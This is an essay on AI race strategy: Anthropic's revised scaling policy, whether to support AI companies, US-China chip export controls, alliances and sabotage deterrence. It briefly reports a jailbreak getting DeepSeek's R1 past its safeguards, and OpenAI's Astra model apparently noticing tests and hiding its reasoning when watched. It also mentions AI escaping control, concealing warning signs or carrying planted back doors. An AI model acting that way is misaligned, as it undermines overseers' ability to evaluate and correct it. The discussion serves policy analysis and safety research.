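- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
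- **All its competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if necessary.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could use it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Its six-week delay of pretraining shows that it will sometimes pause, since nothing it has published suggests that any of these promises required the delay. But it gave up its promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate and a less careful rival is close behind, which is when a promise would matter most.

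#### The case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Karnofsky pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. He thought meeting the old standards for the next level of danger would probably have meant stopping development, perhaps for years. With the evidence still ambiguous, he expected the public to see a pause by one company as a false alarm. He also knew of companies close to the frontier that would treat the pause as an opportunity.

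He gives another reason, less flattering to the company. Staff knew that if they declared a model too dangerous under the old policy, the resulting pause could severely damage Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision, but he wanted people to be able to describe the risk honestly without triggering a penalty.

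This is a good argument against a badly designed promise. It is also evidence that commercial pressure can influence the people who assess risk, even at a company with an unusual interest in safety. The new policy hasn't removed all of that pressure, because Anthropic may still have to delay if it is ahead and decides that a model is highly capable.

#### The case against it

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such promises from AI companies. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The race to the top could reverse if rivals copied Anthropic's weaker promise.

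In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another says that people made career decisions because of it. A third complains that few readers mentioned how much money Karnofsky and Amodei stood to make from Anthropic's share sale. Nobody in the discussion proved these claims.

Karnofsky replied that the claims about promises were probably partly true, but that he had seen few details of who promised what. He also pointed out that his early writing on such policies discussed escape clauses for cases where rivals didn't cooperate. Anthropic had also always been able to revise the policy. Even so, he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it couldn't back out of its commitments.

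Whatever Anthropic intended, a supporter who relied on an unconditional pause was mistaken. In July 2025, when by his own account he was already pushing for the revision, Karnofsky warned against trusting a company because of one governance mechanism or supposedly ironclad commitment. The warning was sound, but it also implies that when an employee describes a company's promise, outsiders should read the text and find out who can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

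### Winning a lead and then slowing down

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead puts in writing the plan to hurry first and be careful later. Under it, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is longer. Whether the plan works depends on what counts as a lead, when the delay starts and how much the company can do before it loses its lead.

Anthropic doesn't define a "significant" lead, and it might never have one, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also needs clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, which will be hard to get while rivals keep their best models secret.

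It does define a highly capable model, with two tests. One is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, which suggests the second test could soon matter.

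The lead may also be far too short. Karnofsky thought the security required by the old policy could take years, while a company with a three-month lead would have only three months to work on it, or somewhat longer if followers depended on the leader's progress. On these figures, Anthropic is unlikely to win a lead long enough to do everything it once thought necessary.

The plan looks better if AI can do the safety work. Karnofsky suggests that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could produce the equivalent of millions of years of work by one person, including much better research on alignment. A short lead might then be enough. But Paul Christiano worries about relying on AI systems that may themselves be misaligned. Someone who doubts that people could check the AI's work should give this plan little weight, however careful the company is.

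Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would know. A company can sincerely intend to slow down at the critical time and still fail to recognize when that time has come.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

People who join or fund AI companies often argue that their choice changes nothing, because somebody else would take their place. This replaceability argument can be false for the whole field even when it is partly true for one company.

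Suppose an engineer at C would do 100 units of work on capabilities each year, and the next-best candidate would do 90. By taking the job, the engineer adds only 10 units to C's work. What happens overall depends on the candidate who didn't get the job:

- If that person leaves AI, the field gains 10 units.
- If that person joins R, then R gains 90 units and the field gains 100.

In the second case, the engineer hardly improves C's chance of winning but speeds up the whole race. This assumes the engineer would otherwise have worked outside AI. If they would have worked for R, and the other candidate now takes that job, the field's total hardly changes.

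The argument also applies to benefits. A safety researcher whose replacement would have been almost as good adds little to the company's safety work. It would be inconsistent for someone with two job offers to assume, without being able to say why, that they are replaceable in the harmful job but not in the useful one. The reason could be a rare skill or more willingness than most people to challenge a manager.

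Karnofsky's claim that most companies would race anyway is a strong version of this argument. If he is right, leaving the field wouldn't improve the world even if everyone who shared your view did the same. But he also says that the main effect of people like him leaving would be to lose talent that works on capabilities for the sake of safety, which implies that their work speeds up AI to some extent. If Anthropic's best staff are there because of its mission, other companies may find them unusually hard to replace.

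Replaceability also changes over time. Wiblin suggested that in 2019 or 2021, when there were fewer serious companies and their leaders were more anxious, a company that sped up or slowed down was more likely to influence the others. Karnofsky agreed to some extent, but thought the effect was never huge. He also thought a delay was worth less then, because people weren't doing much with the extra time. Founding Anthropic in 2021 could therefore have had a much larger effect on the race than taking a job there now.

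In early 2026, a rival took a careful company's place. Desmarais reports that Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI for the military. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal employees to stop using Claude. On 28 February, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War, so Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the military without a supplier. But taking Anthropic's place lost OpenAI some users, who boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude.

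The larger the company, the less a given investment matters. Anthropic raised 65 billion dollars in a single funding round in 2026, and Open Philanthropy's 30 million dollars for OpenAI would have been less than 0.05% of that. A small investor today therefore has almost no effect on the race and no influence over the company. Buying existing shares on the stock market gives the company no new money, except indirectly if the price rises.

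A customer who switches from a careless company to a careful one moves money between rivals, while someone paying for AI for the first time adds money to the race. Either effect is tiny for an individual, but a large employer or government department might be able to ask for something in return for its business, such as the results of an outside safety test.

### Questions to ask before giving support

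Karnofsky recommends judging a company by the whole record of its decisions, compared with those of other companies that are trying to succeed. If he were recruiting someone to Anthropic, he would go through about 20 examples of responsible behaviour. He also says people can do valuable safety work without trusting any AI company. A funder or job-seeker could start with these questions:

- Which of the five ways of helping would my support serve, and does the company have to be first for it to work?
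- Would my money or time go to safety work, or would it mostly help the company keep up?
- Who would take my place if I said no, and where will that person or money go if I say yes?
- What has the company given up that its rivals did not, and can outsiders check?
- Have rivals copied anything from it that made them slower or poorer?
- Who can change the promises I am relying on, and how would I find out?
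- Could I afford to resign and criticise the company in public?

The answers may differ for two jobs at the same company. Someone who makes models harder to misuse could produce methods that every developer adopts, while someone who makes training cheaper mainly helps the company go faster. A person who believes C should win might approve of both jobs, but one who supports C only for its research and the example it sets should be much more doubtful about the second.

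### Signs that should end the support

Supporters who write down in advance what would change their minds could include signs such as these:

- The company raises a danger threshold just as one of its models is about to reach it.
- It has a clear lead but doesn't use it to slow down, although that was its reason for racing.
- It repeatedly moves staff from safety to capabilities when a rival releases a better model.
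- It stops publishing its risk assessments, or hides parts that its outside reviewers think the public should see.
- It punishes employees who report problems.
- It lobbies against rules that it had said the whole industry needed.

If Karnofsky ran a company whose AI could do unlimited harm, and he saw concrete signs that it wanted to, he would stop and do only safety research. If the evidence were less clear, his decision would depend on whether a pause was likely to persuade governments or other companies. Karnofsky himself warns that a capable AI might hide such signs, and many people would want to stop earlier for that reason.

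Some kinds of support are much easier to withdraw than others. A customer can cancel a subscription, and an employee can resign, but a founder can't remove a company from the race once it has thousands of staff and other people's money. A funder can keep some control by paying in stages and setting conditions for each payment. An employee can sell shares when the rules allow and keep enough savings elsewhere to afford to leave.

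## Backing a country or an alliance

A government can try to decide which country gets transformative AI first. It can deny a rival the chips it needs, subsidise its own companies, put the best researchers into a national project, or form an alliance that shares technology with friends and withholds it from everyone else. The trade-off is the same as for someone backing a company, but the rival is a state with nuclear weapons, which could do things far more dangerous than skipping some safety tests.

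Almost all the arguments concern the United States and China, so C now stands for the United States and its allies, and R for China. An official has to estimate how an action would affect C's lead, R's effort and the chance that the two sides ever agree on limits. The table gives rough estimates.

| Action | C's lead | R's effort | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Longer, because R slows down | Slower now, but R has more reason to make its own chips | Probably lower, unless C offers to relax the controls |
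| Subsidies | Longer, because C speeds up | R may match them | Little direct effect |
| National project | Longer if it pools resources and prevents theft | R may start its own project | Probably lower, because of secrecy |
| Alliance of democracies | Longer if all members enforce the controls | Much the same as for export controls | Depends on what the alliance offers R |

### The case for a democratic lead

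Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. He thought a "healthy lead" would let it use some of that lead for extra alignment work while AI was improving fastest. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which criticises the plan, he also wanted Washington to use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime and then oversee it.

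Dario Amodei had a similar worry about who would lead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he discussed how authoritarian governments might use AI to repress people in ways that would be extremely hard to reverse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in early 2026, Amodei explained how a lead could also pay for caution:

1. Democracies stop selling China chips and the machines that make them.
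2. This slows China's progress towards powerful AI by a few years.
3. Democracies spend some of the time they gain on building AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably.
4. Laws and industry standards keep companies within the democracies from racing each other.

Amodei admitted that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. He thought then that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was calling for a slowdown and accepted that a global one would need China's cooperation, but his view of export controls had barely changed.

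A longer lead might also make companies more careful. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. This argument fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Anthropic also gives some evidence that American developers are more careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When a US government agency used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. These tests mostly concern misuse, so they provide less evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligent system.

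The argument works only if someone with authority is willing to use the leader's extra months for safety. Otherwise, a longer lead improves only C's chance of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. When Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, Trump called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Zilan Qian found that few officials in Washington can say how large a lead would allow a slowdown.

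### The case against racing

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* for people who study international relations. They argue that a race to superintelligence could end badly for the United States in three ways: China could overtake it, the rivalry could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI.

A race could make war more likely even before anyone has superintelligence. Militaries would automate faster, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and planes, so both sides might expect to win a war. A state that expected to fall permanently behind might also attack while it still had a chance. Since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's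 advanced chips, a race could make a crisis there more dangerous.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligent AI. But if AI were visibly improving itself, politicians would find the threat easier to believe, so the risk of war could rise sharply towards the end of a race.

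Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs behind such a race make it self-defeating. People want to win because they think superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over everyone else. If they are right, three things follow:

- The rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes.
- If the AI escapes control, it could have decisive power over its makers too.
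- Whoever controls the AI inside the winning country could become a dictator.

If they are wrong, winning matters much less, and a large risk of disaster is harder to justify for the sake of it. Amodei's own argument comes close to this problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggested in June 2026 that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A Chinese official who believed that would have strong reason to act before the gap grew so large.

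The trap is a less convincing objection to a modest lead. AI might be valuable enough to make a democratic lead important, but not so powerful that China would risk nuclear war to prevent that lead. Someone could consistently support a nine-month lead used for safety testing and oppose an attempt to gain permanent dominance. But Chinese officials can't easily tell which of these the United States is aiming for.

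*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that racing takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. They also think spies might steal most of the advantage. They helped write the triple-risk paper too, so the two papers' agreement isn't independent confirmation.

#### Whether China is racing

The risk of provoking China is larger if China isn't already trying as hard as it can. Rendall and his co-authors see little public evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, and they note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches the politics of AI, as saying that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting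 dominance. American technology companies have an interest in that story because it helps them argue against regulation.

Anthropic describes China as a much more determined rival. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI, and its army is buying AI to coordinate drones and help with cyberattacks. Both descriptions could be true, because a government can want its own chips, a modern army and wide use of AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

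Public statements are also weak evidence about a secret project, so an official should consider both possibilities. If China is already going as fast as its chips allow, American controls can slow it and may provoke little extra effort. If it mainly wants to use AI in its factories and offices, an American national project could prompt it to start a race it would otherwise have avoided.

### Chip export controls

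Export controls are the hardest case because they can lengthen a lead that leaves time for caution, but they also give China a reason to think the United States wants to hold it back. Three successive American administrations have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though not consistently. For example, the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

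#### Evidence that the controls work

Chinese companies still can't make enough good chips themselves. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. China can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Leading Chinese developers say a shortage of computing power is one of their main obstacles, and they blame the controls. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company said supplying the restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

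After DeepSeek came close to the best American models in some respects at a lower cost, some people concluded in January 2025 that the export controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls even more important. He later told ChinaTalk that people new to the subject had missed that the cost of AI had been falling for a long time. If everyone's costs are falling, a company with more chips can still train a better model than one with fewer.

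Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. American officials and journalists have reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in South-East Asian data centres with chips they couldn't legally import.

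The smuggling and renting suggest that American chips are very valuable to Chinese developers. They also mean that the controls have restricted China much less than their text implies. China stayed only about seven months behind while the controls were in force, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies and has campaigned for tighter controls. Chinese executives may also exaggerate the shortage to explain disappointing models or to get more help from their government. Anthropic suggests that Chinese officials, by contrast, call the controls futile in order to influence American policy. Shipments, training records and delayed releases would be safer evidence than either side's statements.

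#### How much longer a lead they could create

Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. We can check this roughly with ChinaTalk's figures, in which American companies have 16 times as much computing power and each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

- With a 16-fold advantage and no drafting, the lead would be about 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range.
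- A lead of 24 months without drafting would need about a 167-fold advantage.
- If drafting still recovered half of the lead, even 12 months would need a 167-fold advantage.

Anthropic cites one study that estimates the American advantage at only about 11-fold if the controls become stricter, although it compares the two countries' whole AI sectors rather than their leading companies. On these figures, preventing copying could do more than further chip restrictions. But the old relationship may not last. Anthropic expects companies with more computing power to find better methods faster, especially once AI does much of the research, so a chip advantage could produce a growing lead.

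The benefit of the controls also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Amodei expects the critical period to fall within the next several years, before China can make enough advanced chips of its own. If he is right, the controls restrict China when the lead matters most. If transformative AI is 15 years away, China may have built a complete chip industry by then, partly because the controls gave it a reason to, and the United States would no longer be able to cut off its chip supply.

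Anthropic answers that the controls didn't create China's wish to be self-sufficient. The Chinese government launched Made in China 2025 and a large chip investment fund years before the controls began. That is a good reply to the claim that China would have been content to keep relying on Nvidia. But a ban can still increase China's effort, because Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips now have to buy Huawei's and help improve them.

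#### What they could do to an agreement

China has repeatedly presented chip restrictions as a breach of trust. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced guidance saying that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, but later softened this to a warning about the risks of using them. "Tripping others won't make you run faster," a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The ministry said the guidance was still discriminatory and had seriously undermined the understanding the two countries had just reached at trade talks in Geneva.

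China made the same complaint in November 2026. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that chips would reach China through them. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, covers China's response the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the requirement "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two countries had agreed. He promised China would take "necessary steps" but did not name any.

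China's objections in these statements don't show how much harder an agreement has become, because governments usually object to trade restrictions. The two countries announced their AI dialogue in September despite the controls, but continuing to talk during a chip dispute may be much easier than accepting inspectors.

The earlier sum shows how large the damage to an agreement would have to be. The United States is ahead, so suppose that q is 0.7 and keep the other numbers. If export controls raise q by 5 points, their winner effect is 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.019. We can compare this with a small and a large joint slowdown:

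- If the slowdown would add 5 points to both sides' safety chances, it is worth 0.0455. The controls do net harm if they lower the chance of reaching it by more than about 42 percentage points.
- If it would add 15 points, it is worth 0.1365, and the controls do net harm if they lower the chance by more than about 14 points.

So it would be reasonable to keep the controls if they put only a weak agreement at risk, but much harder to justify them if they might prevent a strong one. If C spends its longer lead on safety and this adds 3 points to sC, the controls are worth about 0.042, and they do net harm only if they lower the chance of the strong agreement by more than about 30 points.

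Hostility matters even if no agreement is possible. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If controls extend the lead from seven months to nine but also raise enmity by about 29%, for example from 0.7 to 0.9, the leader can be no more careful than before. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, but the formula gives a reason to care about how a government explains its controls.

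### The call to slow down in September 2026

In his September essay, Amodei proposed both slowing AI development and tightening export controls. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", to act against smuggling and to restrict remote access to data centres abroad. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

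The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded the next day with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper said Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). On Monday, Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest.

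TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* attributes the Cold War phrase to "Beijing", but it came from the newspaper. The foreign ministry criticised the confrontation and said all parties should work together on AI. An official looking for an opening should give more weight to the ministry's reply, though it didn't accept any limit on China's own developers.

The newspaper's reading was also more than propaganda. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had independently used almost the same phrase about Amodei's plan for an alliance. A reader in Beijing could see that the September essay called for China to cooperate on safety while the United States cut off more of China's chip supply.

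Amodei had to persuade two governments with opposite fears. American officials would say that a slowdown without the controls handed the lead to China, while Chinese officials could say that a slowdown with them was a way to keep China behind. Combining the two didn't win over Trump, who within days dismissed the calls to slow down, saying they could let China overtake the United States.

Chinese leaders also have fears about AI, but they may not be the same as Amodei's. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, published one of his own. The Korea Times reports that he warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system, ideology and critical computer networks. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. Fear of foreign AI might lead China to support rules against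 cyberattacks, but it could also push China to develop its own AI faster. An agreement to slow down needs a shared fear that a country could lose control of its own AI.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doesn't think an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes. The United States could keep its restrictions and drop the talk of defeating China. It could also name conditions for relaxing them, such as letting inspectors check large training runs. Chinese officials might still distrust the offer, but they would have something to gain by accepting it.

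Carefully monitored remote access to data centres in other countries might be a better reward for compliance than chip exports, because it is easier to take back. The United States can't recall a chip after selling it to China, but a data centre's owner can cut off a customer. Washington would give up this option if it permanently closed every route to foreign data centres.

### An alliance that leads first and bargains later

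In June 2026, Amodei set out his plan for an alliance of democracies. Members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, help defend each other, share AI's economic benefits and reject its use for repression. The alliance would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

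An alliance could make export controls harder to avoid, since companies in several countries make essential parts of the equipment. It could also reduce racing among its members if they all followed the same safety rules. But the more valuable membership becomes, the more countries outside it have to fear, and China may respond by forming its own group. The Korea Times reports that Xi Jinping has already called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries and presented China as a leader in open-source AI.

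Amodei wants countries that join the alliance to reject AI-powered tyranny and accept safeguards for civil liberties. These are good conditions for preventing permanent dictatorship, but to meet them the Chinese Communist Party might have to give up tools that help keep it in power. China is therefore unlikely to see membership as a reward for being careful, and the alliance would need to offer it a narrower agreement on safety.

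Other countries may not like the terms either. The November rule applies to five countries that aren't American adversaries, including Indonesia and Brazil, whose support would make an alliance much larger. Extra licences may prevent smuggling, but these countries will also see them as a sign of Washington's distrust. An alliance could exempt a country from the licence rules once that country had shown it could track its chips, which would give its government a reason to help with enforcement.

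The plan to bargain later assumes that a stronger US position will make China more willing to agree. Anthropic says talks on safety are most promising when the United States has a large advantage, but it gives no historical example. A weaker China might accept terms it would reject today. It might also try harder to catch up, or refuse inspections because inspectors could find targets for an attack.

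Another problem with waiting to bargain until one side is far ahead is that the leader has less need to keep its promises as it gets stronger, and the follower knows this. Aschenbrenner's plan raises the same doubt. Rendall and his co-authors point out that under it, Washington would have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An alliance that wants a peaceful bargain should probably begin negotiating while China can still walk away, and agree early on what each side could not do if it won.

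### Subsidies and national projects

Subsidies can create the same lead as export controls but leave less time for safety. Suppose the United States is 24 months from transformative AI and China is 31 months away. Export controls that slow China by three months increase the lead from seven months to ten. Subsidies that speed up the United States by three months also increase it to ten. If the United States then spends three months on extra safety work, it reaches transformative AI after 27 months with the controls but after 24 with the subsidies.

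Subsidies take nothing away from China, so they should cause less resentment. But China can match them, and both countries may then reach dangerous systems sooner with little change in the gap between them. A government could avoid some of this by paying for security against theft instead of larger training runs. Better security makes it harder for rivals to copy the leader's work, which can lengthen the lead without bringing the technology closer.

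A national project would be a much stronger signal. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. Combining the leading companies into a single project would stop them from racing each other and might make the work easier to protect from spies.

But a government that says its project is meant to win a race is telling China that they are in one. The project would probably be secret, so outsiders would find it harder to check the safety work or warn the public. A single government would also control the strongest AI, and Amodei himself worries that AI could let a handful of people run an army without anyone else's cooperation. An official would need good answers about courts, legislatures and independent testing before concluding that a national project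 was safer than several companies.

An international project could avoid making China an opponent. Some researchers have proposed a joint laboratory, or an international monopoly on advanced AI research like the one the United States proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that these proposals face some of the same obstacles as international control of atomic energy. It argues that joint safety research may succeed even if these proposals fail, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

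### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If a national project seemed close to giving one country decisive power, its rival might try to destroy it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 using this danger as a deterrent. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project aimed at dominance through superintelligence, so no country would have much reason to start one. The attacker could begin with a cyberattack and, if that failed, strike the data centres.

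The threat could deter racing even if an attack weren't certain to succeed. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's game, R would stop preferring to race if it expected to lose about a quarter of the value of racing. A 25% chance of a successful attack would be enough if sabotage destroyed all of that value, and a 50% chance if it destroyed half.

These figures depend on R believing that the attack will happen, and critics doubt that it would. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises two of the main difficulties. It isn't clear that cyberattacks could stop a project, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war, so threatening to do it may not deter anyone.

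The attacker also has to know that a project is becoming dangerous before it succeeds, which is difficult because researchers still struggle to measure what AI systems can do. An attacker that waits for proof may act too late, but one that acts on a rumour may start a war over an ordinary training run. Better algorithms could also allow countries to build superintelligence with widely available hardware, leaving no obvious data centre to attack.

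The comparison with nuclear deterrence is therefore weak in one respect, because a country usually knows when another has used a nuclear weapon but may not know when a training run has crossed the line that is supposed to trigger sabotage. The threat would be clearer if both countries agreed in advance on which projects were unacceptable and let inspectors look for them, and those steps would also give them most of what they needed for an agreement to slow down.

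Deterrence by sabotage also undermines the plan to lead first and bargain later. If China can reliably stop an American project, the United States can't turn its lead into lasting dominance and has more reason to negotiate early. Without that ability, China may feel it has to attack while the project is still vulnerable. An American official who supports a national project because it would be decisive should assume that Chinese planners know that argument too.

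## Choosing actions that serve both aims

People who back a company or a country have to judge which side is better and hope that its rivals don't react too strongly. Some actions depend much less on either judgement. We can use the earlier calculation, in which C has a 40% chance of winning, to find them. One extra point of sC adds 0.0040 to the expected value, one of sR adds 0.0042, and one of q adds 0.0038. An action that raises any of these without lowering the others helps on both the competition view and the caution view.

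Raising q is the least reliable of these, because people disagree about which developer is C. The safest candidates make both developers' AI safer without changing the order of the race, or make the future better whoever wins.

### Karnofsky's list

In a 2021 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky named four kinds of work that seemed clearly valuable despite his uncertainty about the two views: alignment research, research on the open strategic questions, improving governments and societies, and getting more people to take the problem seriously. He was less sure about donating, because he thought so few people had worked out what to do that even a trillion dollars sent to the right place wouldn't solve the problem. By 2025 he was much more optimistic about this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he listed 39 projects he wanted to see, many of them ready to start, such as training deceptive models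 to learn how to detect deception.

Alignment research raises both sC and sR if researchers publish it, and it has no obvious effect on who wins. But some of it also makes AI more useful. Karnofsky's first example in 2021 was training models to summarise text using human feedback, and the same general method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A funder can ask whether a company with no interest in safety would pay for the work anyway. If it would, the grant may mostly speed up AI development. Such a company has little reason to pay for a search for hidden loyalties in its own models.

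Even excellent safety research may not end a race. In one version of the game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger grows steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger grows slowly enough, racing remains stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

Strategic research works by changing what people do later. Suppose a funder is considering the earlier help for C, which is worth +0.038 if rivals don't react and −0.013 if both developers' safety falls by 6 points. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is +0.0125, so the funder should help. If research revealed the true case in advance, the funder could help only in the good case, which would raise the average to +0.019. The research is therefore worth about 0.0065, roughly half as much as the help itself. It is worth nothing if the funder would help whatever the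 research found, or if the answer arrives after the money is spent.

Better governments make it less dangerous for any country to win, so this item passes the test easily. But few campaigns make a government wiser or kinder within a few years, and people in different parties disagree about what that would mean. Money is probably better spent on a narrower version, such as laws that stop any winner from abusing its power.

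Finding more people who take the problem seriously is the least certain item on the list. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took it very seriously, and they started two of the leading competitors. Karnofsky wanted people who also took the caution view seriously and cared about the whole world, but someone who spreads the idea can't control which part of it others act on. Concern is also more common than it was in 2021. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Another campaign to raise concern would probably help less now than training people to audit data centres or draft laws.

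### Sharing safety methods with rivals

If C gives its safety methods to R, sR rises and q should hardly change. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rivals, did something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each company could learn about problems its own tests had missed without revealing its training secrets.

The exercise covered only released models, though, and the most dangerous systems may never be released. Tests are also getting less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A shared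 test makes AI safer only if the company acts on a bad or unclear result.

### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of years of research almost for free, and can remove its safeguards. Protecting the leader's weights preserves its lead and keeps the model away from people who would be careless with it. When C leads, this appeals to people on both sides. If R leads, better security at R keeps C behind, so someone who strongly prefers C might object.

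Better security may extend the lead only modestly. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, and there is a 20% chance that a theft will cut this to one month. The expected lead is then 5.8 months. Security that halves the chance of theft adds 0.6 months (about 18 days), less than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next model, partly to improve security. A delay of that length would need other justifications, such as protecting later models too or keeping a dangerous system from criminals.

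Karnofsky wants security teams to worry about sabotage as well as theft. Someone who plants a secret loyalty or back door in a model could do harm no matter who wins the race, and ordinary defences against copying the model might not stop them.

Secrecy can also damage trust. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A company should be able to secure its model weights without making its staff afraid to report a danger.

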